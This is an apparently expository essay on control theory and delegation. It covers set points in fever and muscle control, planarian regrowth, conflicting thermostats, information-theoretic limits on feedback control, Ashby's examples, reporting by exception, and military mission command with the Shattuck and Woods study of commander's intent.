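The finding counts against Merton's version but not against Powers's first level. Powers's first-level loops control tendon strain, and their references go straight to the spinal neurons that drive the muscle, so he would expect the muscle to become active without waiting for the spindle. But a plain order to contract would produce the same sequence, so Vallbo's timings don't support Powers. Applying the test for the controlled variable to the strain could distinguish Powers's explanation from a plain order.

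Later work has also weakened the claim that the brain always drives muscle and spindle together. *Human muscle spindles are wired to function as controllable signal-processing devices* (2022) argues that most of the support for it comes from contractions in which the limb stayed still or from unnaturally slow and restricted movements. The limb stayed still in Vallbo's experiments. *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation* (2021) reports that spindle firing and stretch reflexes changed while people were preparing to move, depending on where they were about to go. The experimenters inferred part of this from firing that didn't drop when they expected it to, and they didn't trace where in the brain the tuning came from. Still, the finding suggests that the brain can adjust the sensor separately from the muscle, as Merton supposed, even if it doesn't start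 movements that way.

The broader idea that the brain specifies something like a length has outlasted Merton's mechanism. *Low Gain Servo Control During the Kohnstamm Phenomenon* (2018) describes a view in which a descending command sets the desired length and the stretch reflex corrects the movement towards it. A related proposal, the *equilibrium-point hypothesis*, is that the brain sets the threshold length at which the stretch reflex begins to act, and has no other influence on the spinal circuit. *A multi-joint model of quiet, upright stance* (2017) adopts this as an approximation. In its equations, a muscle's activation grows exponentially with the amount by which the sensed joint angle exceeds the threshold, with an allowance for speed.

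The threshold in this model works like the inner dial in the heating example. At the threshold the reflex produces no force, so an arm holding up a weight comes to rest with the muscle somewhat longer than the threshold. To hold a heavier weight in the same position, the brain has to set a shorter threshold. Even if someone could read the threshold off the nerves, it would differ from the posture the person wanted.

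### Fever

Fever is a well-known case of a body changing its own target. A person coming down with flu may have a temperature of 38 °C and still shiver, turn pale and ask for another blanket. A runner who has overheated to 38 °C flushes, sweats and looks for shade. These opposite responses to the same temperature make sense if the flu has raised the patient's target to 39 °C while the runner's is still about 37 °C. When the fever breaks, the target drops below the patient's actual temperature, and the patient starts to sweat like the runner.

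Fever and heatstroke also respond differently to drugs. During an infection, immune signals trigger the production of prostaglandin E2, which acts on the part of the brain that regulates temperature. Aspirin and ibuprofen block this production, so they bring down a fever, but they don't help with heatstroke and hardly affect a healthy person's temperature.

Lizards provide a cleaner test because they regulate their temperature mostly by moving between warm and cool places. In the 1970s, Matthew Kluger and his colleagues injected desert iguanas with bacteria and found that the animals chose warmer spots and kept their bodies about two degrees hotter than before. Since lizards can't produce a fever by shivering and have to move somewhere warmer, this is good evidence that the infection changes the temperature they regulate towards, and not just how much heat their tissues give off.

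Some physiologists, including Andrej Romanovsky, think the brain does not store a number for body temperature. They describe shivering, sweating and the narrowing of blood vessels as separate loops, each with its own threshold, and regard the usual 37 degrees as the point where these loops balance. Prostaglandin is thought to work by quieting neurons that respond to warmth, so the brain acts as though the body were colder than it is.

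A controller that acts only on the gap between target and reading behaves the same whether its target rises by two degrees or its reading falls by two. Merton's spindle relied on the same equivalence. "Raised target" therefore accurately describes what a fever does to the body's behavior, whichever part of the mechanism has changed.

### Two-headed flatworms

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece cut from the middle normally grows a head at its front wound and a tail at its back one. Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University kept such pieces for a few days in octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighboring cells exchange ions and small molecules. Some of the pieces grew a head at each end. When the experimenters later cut both heads off these worms in plain water, long after the octanol was gone, the middles grew two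 heads again.

In experiments published in 2017, about a quarter of the treated worm pieces grew two heads, and most of the others looked normal. But when the researchers cut up the normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The brief treatment had caused a lasting change in all the worms that showed only when they had to regrow. The researchers found that this change was accompanied by an altered pattern of voltages across the worms' cells, and that manipulating the voltages again could restore normal regrowth.

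Levin describes this as rewriting the worm's target morphology, the shape it regrows toward. Two observations support this description. Pieces of very different shapes and sizes regrow into the same kind of worm, and a normal-looking worm can carry the altered pattern, so whatever guides regrowth is separate from the worm's current body.

The first observation does not prove that anything represents the whole worm. In *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007) take cases where different processes lead to the same outcome as a sign that a higher level is selecting by results. One of their examples is an enzyme that two species of bacteria build quite differently, but which works in either species when experimenters swap the two versions. The experimenters themselves suggested a simpler explanation, that the versions share the features essential to the job.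 Auletta and colleagues accept that this is part of the answer but not all of it. In the same way, pieces of flatworm might reach a common shape because they all follow the same local rules.

The Wnt pathway, a chemical signal that planarian cells use to mark the rear of the animal, is a well-supported candidate for such rules. When other laboratories silenced a gene in that pathway, worms grew heads where their tails should have been. On this account, each wound grows a head or a tail depending on the local signal, and octanol leaves the system near the tipping point between the two.

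The ratio also counts against a simple reading of "target". A worm whose target was two heads should grow two heads whenever someone cuts it, but the normal-looking worms did so only about a quarter of the time. A switch that can settle in either of two states explains this more easily, and Levin's group has used the word "switch". Such a switch is a version of Joslyn's ball in a valley, and the treatment may have changed the shape of the valley without giving the worm anything to compare itself with.

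The word "target" would clearly be right if someone showed that the tissue senses how its shape differs from a two-headed one and acts to reduce the difference. An experimenter could test this by disturbing a worm halfway through regrowing, in a way that the local signals have no built-in response to, and seeing whether it still grows two heads by another route. Until then, the experiments establish only that a brief intervention can lastingly change which body a worm regrows, not that the worm contains a target in the sense that a thermostat does.

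### When two controllers share a variable

In all these cases, the lower loop works to one target at a time, even if several systems contribute to that target. By contrast, Benson-Tilsen's furnace and air conditioner each have their own target for the same room. The heating formula shows the effect.

If it is 20 °C outside and the furnace, with K at 9, has a target of 32 °C (about the 90 °F of his example), the room settles at 30.8 °C and the furnace supplies 10.8 degrees' worth of heat. Suppose a weak air conditioner with a target of 18 °C is then switched on, and it removes one degree's worth of heat for every degree the room is above that target. The room cools by only 1.2 degrees, to 29.6 °C, but the furnace now has to supply 21.3 degrees' worth of heat, almost twice as much.

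If the air conditioner is as sensitive as the furnace, the room settles at 24.7 degrees. That is only 4.7 degrees warmer than outdoors, yet the furnace supplies 65 degrees' worth of heat and the air conditioner removes 61. Both miss their targets by about seven degrees. Making either machine more sensitive would increase the effort and mostly shift the error to the other machine.

Outer controllers that keep adding up their shortfalls make the conflict worse. If each machine has one, no temperature meets both targets, so each controller keeps driving its machine harder until one machine reaches its limit. If the air conditioner reaches its limit first, the furnace heats the room to 32 while the air conditioner runs at full power without reaching its target. The air conditioner's outer controller then winds up, as happened on the cold night.

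Sharing equipment doesn't have to cause this. Powers wrote a simulation with up to 500 control systems that all acted on the same variables. Each controlled a different weighted sum of those variables, with random weights. The systems could still bring their sums close to their separate targets, as long as each one's effects on the variables matched the weights in its own sum. When two sums were nearly the same, the systems approached their targets slowly and needed enormous outputs. The furnace and the air conditioner are the extreme case, in which both sums are the temperature of the room.

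In an example from the same paper, one person adjusts the voltage of a motor to keep its temperature constant. If a fan cools the motor, she has to raise the voltage, which speeds the motor up. She could use the same knob to hold the speed constant instead, but then the temperature would drift. A second person who tried to control the speed with that knob would therefore conflict with her, even though one has a target for speed and the other for temperature.

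A household can stop its furnace and air conditioner from working against each other by controlling both with one thermostat. The resident sets, say, 20 degrees for heating and 24 for cooling, and neither machine runs between those temperatures.

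## Why must whoever sets the goals keep watching and resetting them?

The resident can leave the thermostat alone for months once she has set its two temperatures, but most superiors have to attend to their subordinates more often. Benson-Tilsen thinks this has to do with superiority itself. Because the subordinate's control is narrower than the superior's, the subordinate often needs new information and criteria from above, so cybernetic control tends to come with continuing oversight. His examples are adjusting one's posture, issuing new orders, and opening or closing a throttle.

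He doesn't spell out how narrowness leads to oversight. The missing step is probably that meeting a target gives the superior what it wants only under certain conditions, and a narrow subordinate can't tell when those conditions have changed. If so, narrowness alone doesn't create the need for oversight. A thermostat is about as narrow as a subordinate can be, but it needs little attention because most of what changes from week to week is the weather, which it can handle. The need for oversight depends on how often there are changes that matter to the superior and that the subordinate can't detect or correct.

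(The throttle is a poor example by Benson-Tilsen's own definition. It applies no criterion, so a driver who works it is using a tool. An engine with a governor that holds a set speed would fit better.)

### Loops, reports and new targets

The word "feedback" can refer to the subordinate's own loop, to reports that go up to the superior, or to new targets that come down. Different changes call for different flows:

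| What changes | The thermostat's own loop | Report to the resident | New setting from the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a window on a mild day | Corrects it | Not needed | Not needed |
| The night is too cold for the heater | Falls short at full power | Needed | No use; she has to do something else |
| She goes on holiday | Heats an empty house | Not needed | Needed |
| A draft makes 20 degrees feel cold | Holds 20 degrees | Needed, about comfort | Needed |
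| A lamp warms the thermometer | Lets the room get cold | Needed, from another source | Helps until she moves the lamp |

In the lamp example, a report from the thermostat is useless because its display still reads 20. A control loop can't correct for a fault in its only sensor, so the resident needs a second thermometer, or her own cold hands, to tell that something is wrong.

Whoever sets the goals can also send new information without setting a new target. A thermostat can't use it, because it can only take a setting, but a commander who hears that the enemy has crossed the river may change his plans without waiting for new orders.

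A superior who watches only the outcome learns less when its subordinate does the job well, just as Ashby's error-controlled regulator loses information by succeeding. The room stays near 20 degrees whether the heater is using a tenth of its power or nearly all of it, so the resident gets no warning until the heater reaches its limit. If she also knows how many hours a day it runs, she can buy a bigger one before the cold weather. Reports are therefore more useful if they cover the subordinate's effort as well as its results.

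### What a bit of observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out a limit on what a controller gains by watching. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If a system X is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the states. Eight equally likely states give 3 bits, and a state known for certain gives 0. *Open-loop* control means acting without looking, and *closed-loop* control means letting the action depend on an observation. Their result is

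ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the drop in entropy the controller achieves when it observes the system, and ΔH_open is the largest drop it could achieve without observing. C is the controller's state after observing, which determines its action, and I(X;C) is the number of bits of information C carries about X. So each bit of observation can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best control without observation could remove.

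Suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off. The resident wants it off, but she has only a button that toggles it. Without looking, she can't reduce the uncertainty, because the odds stay even whether or not she presses the button. If she can see the lamp, she gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp ends up off. A report that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.53 bits, and acting on it reduces the entropy of the lamp's state by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0.47.

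If the superior had a proper off switch, she wouldn't need to watch the system. An action that leads to the same result from every starting state can be used without knowing which state the system is in.

Information doesn't always help as much as the limit allows. Suppose the lamp is off nine times out of ten and the report is still wrong one time in ten. The report carries about 0.21 bits, but she can't use them. When she hears that the lamp is on, the report is as likely to be wrong as right. If she presses the button each time she hears this, the lamp is still on one time in ten, the same as if she had never pressed it. Pressing at random would be worse. Touchette and Lloyd prove that no random mixture of blind actions beats the best single one, so a superior who gets no reports gains nothing by varying orders at random.

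*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a second proof of the limit. After looking, a controller is in effect a blind controller that faces a narrower range of possible states. Looking removes I(X;C) bits of uncertainty on average, and the action can then remove at most ΔH_open more. Pooling the cases for different observations can't reduce the uncertainty further. The proof requires ΔH_open to be the largest reduction blind control could achieve from any starting distribution, because looking changes the distribution that the controller acts on.

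This detail matters in practice because a short report can help a lot when the superior has strong orders to choose between. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. Order A moves it to room 1 if it is in room 1 or 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Order B moves it to room 1 if it is in room 3 or 4, to room 3 if it is in room 1, and to room 4 if it is in room 2. If the superior doesn't know where the robot is, either order lowers the entropy only from 2 bits to 1.5. But a one-bit report of which pair of rooms the robot is in lets the superior choose the order that will certainly bring it to room 1, which removes both bits. The report improves the result by 1.5 bits, more than it contains. The limit still holds, because each order removes a whole bit by itself once the robot is known to be in the right pair.

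The limit applies to how predictable the result is, whether or not the superior wanted that result. By this measure, a report that is always wrong is as good as one that is always right, because it reliably leaves the lamp on. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy. Their formula also covers only a single action, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the analysis to more general measures of cost.

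### Errors that grow

If someone opens a door for a minute, the room drifts back to its old temperature even without a thermostat. Some other errors grow until someone corrects them. The *data-rate theorem* states how much information it takes to keep such errors within bounds. As *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts, various researchers have proved versions of it under different assumptions. For a linear system, the condition is

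R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over every i for which |λᵢ| is greater than 1

R is the number of bits per step that the channel can carry from whoever observes the system to whoever corrects it. Each λᵢ is the factor by which one independent part of the error is multiplied in each step if nobody corrects it. If one part doubles, a second grows by half and a third shrinks, the channel has to carry more than 1 + 0.58 bits per step, and the shrinking part adds nothing.

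A single error that doubles at each step shows where the number comes from. Suppose the error lies within a range one unit wide, which becomes two units wide a step later. One bit is enough to report which half the error is in, and a correction can then move that half back to the center, so the range is one unit wide again. But at exactly one bit per step the range never shrinks, and each new disturbance widens it permanently, so the channel has to carry more than one bit per step.

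Touchette and Lloyd used the logistic map, often used as a simple model of a population limited by crowding, to show why correction must continue. Each value is r times the previous value times one minus the previous value. When r is 3.7825, the values jump irregularly around a balance point at 0.7355. A controller can hold them there by adjusting r slightly whenever a value falls close to that point. In one run, Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller on at step 50 and the values settled down. When they switched it off at step 150, the irregular jumps returned at once. Small errors near the balance point grow by a factor of about 1.78 per step, so the controller needs about 0.83 bits of information per step to hold the values there, no matter how long it has already done so.

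Noise on the channel makes control harder. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that the channel's capacity must still be at least log₂ of the growth factor, but on many noisy channels large errors remain fairly common even when the system is under control. Longer runs of bad reports are exponentially less likely, but the error grows exponentially during a run. For example, if one report in four is lost and the error doubles with each loss, there is about a one in a thousand chance that any given five reports in a row will all be lost, multiplying the error by 32.

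The information has to flow only between whatever senses the error and whatever corrects it, and both can be inside the subordinate. If uncorrected, the lean of a broom balanced upright on someone's palm roughly doubles every fifth of a second, so keeping it up takes a little more than five bits of information a second. The person holding the broom sees the lean and corrects it with her hand, and a superior can tell her where to carry the broom without knowing which way it leans. The superior has to watch the growing errors that the subordinate leaves uncorrected.

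### The general's signallers

Ashby's exercise about the general shows what happens when too much has to go through the superior. An enemy army has ten divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day, which makes ten million bits in all. The general has ten signallers. Each of them can transmit 60 letters a minute for 8 hours a day, at 2 bits a letter:

10 × 60 × 60 × 8 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day

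The general's signallers bring him less than 6 percent of the enemy's variety, which Ashby, in his printed answer, calls "grossly insufficient" for complete regulation. He would need 174 signallers to receive all of it.

More signallers wouldn't solve the problem, though, because the general also has to give orders. In a follow-up question, Ashby assumes the general can dictate 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits a day. Even if he knew everything, his orders could provide less than 4 percent of what complete regulation might require.

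Suppose instead that he divides the front among a hundred commanders, each with ten signallers and able to dictate as fast as he can. If the enemy's variety divides evenly, each commander faces 100,000 bits a day, well within both limits. The general can then use his own signallers for reports on what the commanders can't handle. This arithmetic assumes that the parts of the front don't affect each other. When they do, someone has to coordinate them, and some of the load returns to the general.

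He may also need to know less than the full ten million bits, because the surroundings may absorb some of the enemy's variety. If a river stops the enemy from advancing on one side, many of the maneuvers on that side make no difference.

In another of Ashby's exercises, a narrow channel is enough to control a ship. The telegraph from the bridge to the engine room can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds, which is 0.63 bits a second. The wheel can take one of fifty positions every second, which is 5.64 bits a second. These controls are normally sufficient in practice, so Ashby infers that gusts, traffic, shoals and the like don't usually bring more than about 6.3 bits of disturbance a second. The telegraph needs so little capacity partly because the captain sets a target speed and leaves the boilers to the engine room.

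### Late reports

The discussion so far has assumed that every report arrives in time. Nobody could balance a broom by following instructions over the telephone, even though the line could easily carry five bits a second. If it took half a second to describe the lean and receive an instruction, the lean would grow more than fivefold during the delay.

Delay can do harm even when errors don't grow by themselves. Suppose a room is 4 degrees too warm, and that at each step the superior orders a correction equal to the whole reported error. With a current report, the error is gone after one step. The table gives the error at each step for this and three other cases:

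| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current report, full correction | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report one step old, full correction | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Report two steps old, full correction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −8 | −4 |
| Report one step old, half correction | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

If each report is one step old, the first correction comes a step late and removes the error. But the next report still shows the old error, so the superior corrects it again and makes the room 4 degrees too cold. This cycle repeats every six steps forever. If each report is two steps old, the swings keep growing, so it would have been better to leave the room alone.

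Correcting only half of the reported error makes the swings die out but slows the response. A superior can also record its orders and subtract the corrections that the report doesn't yet reflect. It then stops ordering the same correction twice, and in the one-step case the error is gone by step 2. The record doesn't help with a new disturbance, which the superior can't see until the next report. Chin and colleagues count lagging indicators and badly timed actions among the ways a control loop can fail.

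Partial corrections also make sense when reports are current but inaccurate. Suppose the room is typically 2 degrees off target and the thermometer is typically off by 2 degrees too. If the superior corrects the whole reported error, the room ends up off by the thermometer's error, which is still typically 2 degrees. Correcting half brings the typical error down to 1.4 degrees. For errors that follow a bell curve, Touchette and Lloyd show that the best fraction to correct is P/(P + N), where P is the variance (the typical size squared) of the room's error and N is the variance of the thermometer's.

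### When can the superior stop watching?

The superior can safely ignore its subordinate for long periods if errors shrink by themselves or if the subordinate can correct all the likely ones. This reduces the need for both reports and new targets. But a superior that stops watching may not notice when the surroundings stop being stable, since it learned that they were stable by watching them. Occasional inspections protect against this with little effort, provided that things can't go badly wrong between them.

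Constant resetting also becomes unnecessary if the subordinate has the full criterion. A resident who wants to be comfortable without spending too much might change her thermostat dial whenever the weather or the price of gas changes. She could instead give a more capable controller her preferred temperature range, budget and holiday dates, and let it reset the dial. This saves her a lot of trouble if she has thought of everything. But if she forgot to tell it that her cat stays home during the holidays, the controller will let the house go cold, and without reports she won't find out until she gets back.

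*Reporting by exception* means the subordinate reports only when something leaves its permitted range. In Ashby's example of twenty mechanics and two thousand air-conditioned rooms, hourly reports from every room would come to 48,000 a day. If one room in a hundred leaves its range on a given day, reporting by exception reduces this to about 20.

A room that sends no message is normally within its range, but its sensor may be broken. If every room sends one routine signal a day to confirm that its sensor works, the total rises to 2,020 messages, still only about 4 percent of the number of hourly reports. The mechanics may then take up to a day to discover a broken sensor.

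The permitted range is itself a criterion that somebody has to choose in advance. If it covers only temperature, damp air will not trigger a report. Small errors within the range can also add up across many rooms. If a shared cooling plant is failing, a thousand rooms might each be half a degree too warm without triggering a report.

Reporting by exception works best when trouble builds up gradually. Ashby gives the example of a land animal, which passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst. These smaller errors provide the information needed to prevent the fatal one. A pipe that bursts without leaking first gives no such warning, so a report sent after it has burst comes too late to prevent the damage.

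Engineers apply a similar idea to the control loop itself. In *event-triggered control*, a sensor sends a measurement, or a controller sends a new command, only when the error passes a threshold, instead of at fixed times. This reduces messages and wear on the machinery when conditions are quiet. But the messages tend to come all at once, because many errors share a cause. Mechanics who can handle 20 rooms a day can keep up in an ordinary summer, but on the first morning of a heat wave they may get reports from several hundred.

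## How are people steered by orders and objectives?

When all of a commander's units run into trouble in the first hour of a battle, he can't attend to them all at once, so a lot depends on what he told them beforehand. Some orders prescribe movements, such as which road to take and when to leave. Others state a task, its purpose and the limits within which the subordinate may choose how to do it. Armies call the approach built on the second kind *mission command*. In Benson-Tilsen's terms it is goal delegation, because the officer who receives the order has to find his own means in situations that nobody foresaw.

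### One order written twice

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river at a town called Hollen before enemy reserves arrive. Its commander sends a company, about a hundred soldiers under a captain, ahead to the bridge. A detailed order might read:

> Leave camp at 0300. Take Mill Road to the bridge at Hollen. By 0500, put two platoons on the far bank and one on the near bank. Hold these positions until relieved.

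The same order in the style of mission command might read:

> Secure the bridge at Hollen by 0500, so that the brigade can start crossing at 0600 and be over the river before enemy reserves arrive at about 0900. Do not go north of the railway, because our artillery will fire there. Report when the bridge is secure, or as soon as you know that it won't be.

The captain arrives at 0430 and finds that the enemy has blown up the bridge. Under the detailed order, he can't put anyone on the far bank, so he guards the near bank and radios for instructions. If the brigade answers within ten minutes, the order does little harm. But if the radio is dead, he can't tell from the order whether the brigade needs this bridge, any crossing, or just a guard on the town. When the brigade arrives at 0600, he is still guarding the destroyed bridge.

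Under the second order, he knows what the bridge was for. His map shows a ford three kilometers upstream, south of the railway. He takes the company there and sends a runner to redirect the brigade. He has failed at his task, but the brigade may still get across in time.

His initiative could also make things worse. Suppose the riverbed at the ford is too soft for trucks, and the brigade has engineers who can lay a portable bridge over the gap in ninety minutes if someone holds the near bank. The captain, who knew the brigade's goal but not its capabilities, has then left the one place where it needed him. He would have done better to stay put, as the detailed order required.

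Unlike the inner controller in a cascade, a captain with a mission order knows his superior's target as well as his own. If he understands how the two targets are connected, he can change his own when he can't reach his superior.

### From Prussia to the present manuals

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the approach to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. The reformers realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who took charge of that staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable much beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He also thought that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work until he has more than he can do.

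According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, Moltke was appalled by the amount of paper that went into orders at the staff's annual war games. He wrote in 1858 that an order should generally contain only what the subordinate can't determine for himself in pursuing his goals. The rule is hard to apply because the superior has to know what the subordinate can work out. At Hollen, the captain couldn't have worked out that the engineers had a portable bridge, so by Moltke's rule that information belonged in the order.

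The historian Martin Samuels quotes a rule from German regulations against detailed instructions where circumstances may change before the order takes effect. Under this rule, the commander should instead give his general views and leave the method open, which makes the order a "directive".

Spohn, an early twentieth-century German officer whose writing on command has appeared in English in The Tactical Notebook, described what happens when an order carelessly mixes the two styles. A battalion has orders to occupy a hill to cover its regiment's left flank. The regiment then moves, and the major commanding the battalion must either leave the flank unprotected or abandon the hill. Spohn considered the order contradictory and blamed the superior who gave it. Current American doctrine would expect the major to leave the hill, because the purpose takes priority once the task no longer serves it.

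The U.S. Army's 1905 field regulations directed officers to stress the object and leave the means open. The emphasis on intent later faded and returned more than once. Ryan, in *Initiative and Intent* (1997), found that it followed the army's enthusiasm for decentralized command and regained prominence in 1982. The British Army took up mission command in the 1980s under General Nigel Bagnall, and its written doctrine differs very little from the U.S. Army's. It requires a commander to make sure that subordinates understand his intent, the effect they are to achieve and why. He must also give them enough resources, keep his control measures to a minimum and let them decide how to proceed.

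### What goes into an order

A standard American order has five paragraphs, which cover the situation, the mission, the execution, supplies and support, and who commands and how to reach them. The parts that do the steering are spread across these paragraphs:

| Part | What it contains | In the order for Hollen |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Who does what, when, where and why | The company secures the bridge by 0500 so that the brigade can cross |
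| Commander's intent | The wider purpose and the state of affairs the commander wants at the end | The whole brigade is over the river before 0900 |
| Constraints | What the subordinate must do or may not do | Stay south of the railway |
| Reports | What the superior needs to hear, and when | The bridge is secure, or it won't be |

*Commander's intent* is the part of an order that should still help when the rest no longer applies. According to the U.S. Army's manual, it should be short enough that soldiers two levels down can remember it without the written order. It may also list "key tasks" that the whole force must accomplish, with the purpose of each. The commander should write it himself and preferably deliver it in person, so that subordinates can ask questions.

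Ryan distinguished a commander's *intent*, the broad aim, from his *intentions*, the plan for reaching it, and complained that officers and manuals had used the words interchangeably since 1905. The difference matters at Hollen because "Cross by the bridge, then turn east" is an intention, and troops can't follow it if the bridge is gone.

In practice, instructions tend to crowd out the purpose in commanders' statements of intent. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of these statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. During an exercise in the Californian desert, one brigade commander took pride in a long statement that mostly told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked him later in the exercise to clarify a mission, he replied with some irritation that if the battalion got this one thing wrong, another force wouldn't be able to get through. That reply probably expressed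 his intent better than the long statement did.

Limits, like objectives, can steer people without specifying every action. A commander who writes "stay south of the railway" doesn't have to list the permitted routes, and the captain can use any route south of it, including ones the commander doesn't know about. Giving the reason for a limit also helps. If the captain knows that the limit is meant to keep his men clear of artillery fire, he can at least ask whether it still applies once the artillery stops for good at 0400.

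### What comes back

In the manual's description of control, the commander compares the actual situation with the end state he wants and decides whether to adjust the plan to close the gap. This is a control loop with subordinates as its main sensors, so mission command depends on reports at least as much as detailed command does.

Subordinates should first report back before they act. American officers distinguish a *confirmation brief*, in which subordinates repeat the order and its purpose right after receiving it, from a *backbrief*, in which they explain later how they plan to carry it out. A confirmation brief catches misheard words, while a backbrief can catch a misunderstood purpose, because the plan shows what the subordinate took the purpose to be. If the captain had mentioned in his backbrief that he would head for the ford if the bridge was down, his superior could have told him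 about the engineers.

The American manual's model case is an exchange of letters from the Civil War. On April 4, 1864, Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could get. Grant said he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but asked for Sherman's plan as soon as possible. Sherman sent it six days later, adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or a third Union general, Nathaniel Banks. This showed Grant that Sherman understood how his campaign was supposed to help the others.

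During the operation, a subordinate whose orders no longer fit the situation should tell his commander and recommend what to do. If he can't get through, or the opportunity won't last, he must act within his commander's intent and report when he can. Where possible, he announces what he is about to do and goes ahead unless his commander forbids it. This gives the commander a chance to stop a mistake without making everyone wait for approval. However, the subordinate then treats silence as consent, even if the commander is silent only because his radio has failed.

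Spohn's advice for that case, which appears in The Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent*, was to write every order as if no messenger would ever arrive with a correction. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* draws the same lesson from modern threats to communications, arguing that the more likely communications are to fail, the clearer the intent has to be. Clear orders can't fully replace later feedback, because a commander can correct in advance only the misunderstandings he thinks of.

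### How often do subordinates get it right?

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) reports an experiment on how well officers communicate their intent to other officers. Lawrence Shattuck was an army officer who taught at West Point, and David Woods studied human control of complex systems at Ohio State University.

Four active-duty U.S. Army battalions took part: two armored, one mechanized infantry and one cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him.

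An investigator read all these orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something blocked the companies from completing their mission, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. The destroyed bridge at Hollen is an example. In the second, the companies succeeded with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next. The investigator made sure that the statement of intent gave enough guidance in both cases.

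Each battalion commander explained how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then received the same reports and thought aloud on videotape about what they would do. The battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether the responses matched their intent. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers.

The study covered four battalions, each with four company commanders, and each company commander responded to two reports, which made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched what they wanted in 17 episodes, or 53 percent. In three of the 17, the company commander chose to stay where he was because he misread the information, and this happened to be what his superior wanted. In another three, the response differed substantially from the superior's, but the superior accepted it because the company commander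 was "thinking along the right lines". Shattuck and Woods counted all six as mismatches, which leaves 11 matches in 32 episodes, or 34 percent.

The right figure depends on the question, but all three candidates are low for an army that relies on intent. The intent got through and guided the decision in 11 cases. Adding the three lucky matches, but not the three lenient ones, gives 14 cases (44 percent) in which the company would have done what the battalion commander had in mind. Adding the lenient matches as well gives 17 cases in which the superior could live with the result.

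The company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion order, and they recognized that they would have to coordinate with neighboring units. Those who didn't match it generally didn't mention the intent statement. One ordered a maneuver that he had no time to complete. A few refused to act without more information, and some stuck to their assigned mission even though events in a neighboring area had put the larger goal at risk. The company commanders had served under their superiors for anywhere from one week to 21 months, and the length of service showed no clear link with their success.

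The study covered only 32 episodes. Even if they were independent, the result of 34 percent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 52 percent. But they weren't independent, since each battalion commander's writing and judgment affected a quarter of them.

It also had no comparison group working under detailed orders, so it can't show that stating intent works worse than prescribing movements. In the first kind of situation, a prescribed movement would have been useless anyway. A matching decision also isn't necessarily a good one, since a company commander might have seen something that his superior missed. A one-off answer to a report leaves out the conversation that might have followed, in which the superior could have corrected a bad idea before anyone acted on it.

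Some of the failures probably came from how the commander's intent was written. Shattuck and Woods found that the sections on method were often very specific, laying out a single path to the end state that was no help once something unexpected blocked it. They argue that the intent should instead define a range of acceptable solutions and let the subordinate choose among them. They also point to ambiguity, since the commander explains his intent in one situation and the subordinate has to interpret it later in a different one. Battalion and company commanders sometimes didn't even agree on what a doctrinal term like "delay" meant.

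### Can training close the gap?

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a simple remedy, a folding card that fits in a cargo pocket. They distinguish explicit intent, which the order states, from implicit intent, which covers the expectations and limits that the leader leaves unstated. The card prompts the leader to describe a scenario, ask a series of "what if" questions, and discuss each answer and the reasons behind it.

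A trial of the card involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Some teams came from a single unit, and others were random groups of captains on a course, each under a random leader. The soldiers spent about 25 minutes learning to use the card, then discussed one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes, filling in questionnaires before and after the discussion. Seventy percent said they had learned something about the leader's intent. The match between subordinates' and leaders' answers rose significantly, as did two measures of team cohesion. Satisfaction was moderate, at 3.67 on a five-point scale.

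A group of strangers would probably learn something about their leader from an hour of any conversation. Orvis and colleagues report no control group, so unstructured conversation, or just answering the same questions twice, might have produced the same gains. They reported the gains only in charts and measured them immediately. They also compared answers to a questionnaire, whereas Shattuck compared decisions in a situation that the subordinates hadn't discussed. The study supports the modest claim that leaders and subordinates can bring their stated views closer in an afternoon, but nobody has shown that using this card would raise the 34 percent.

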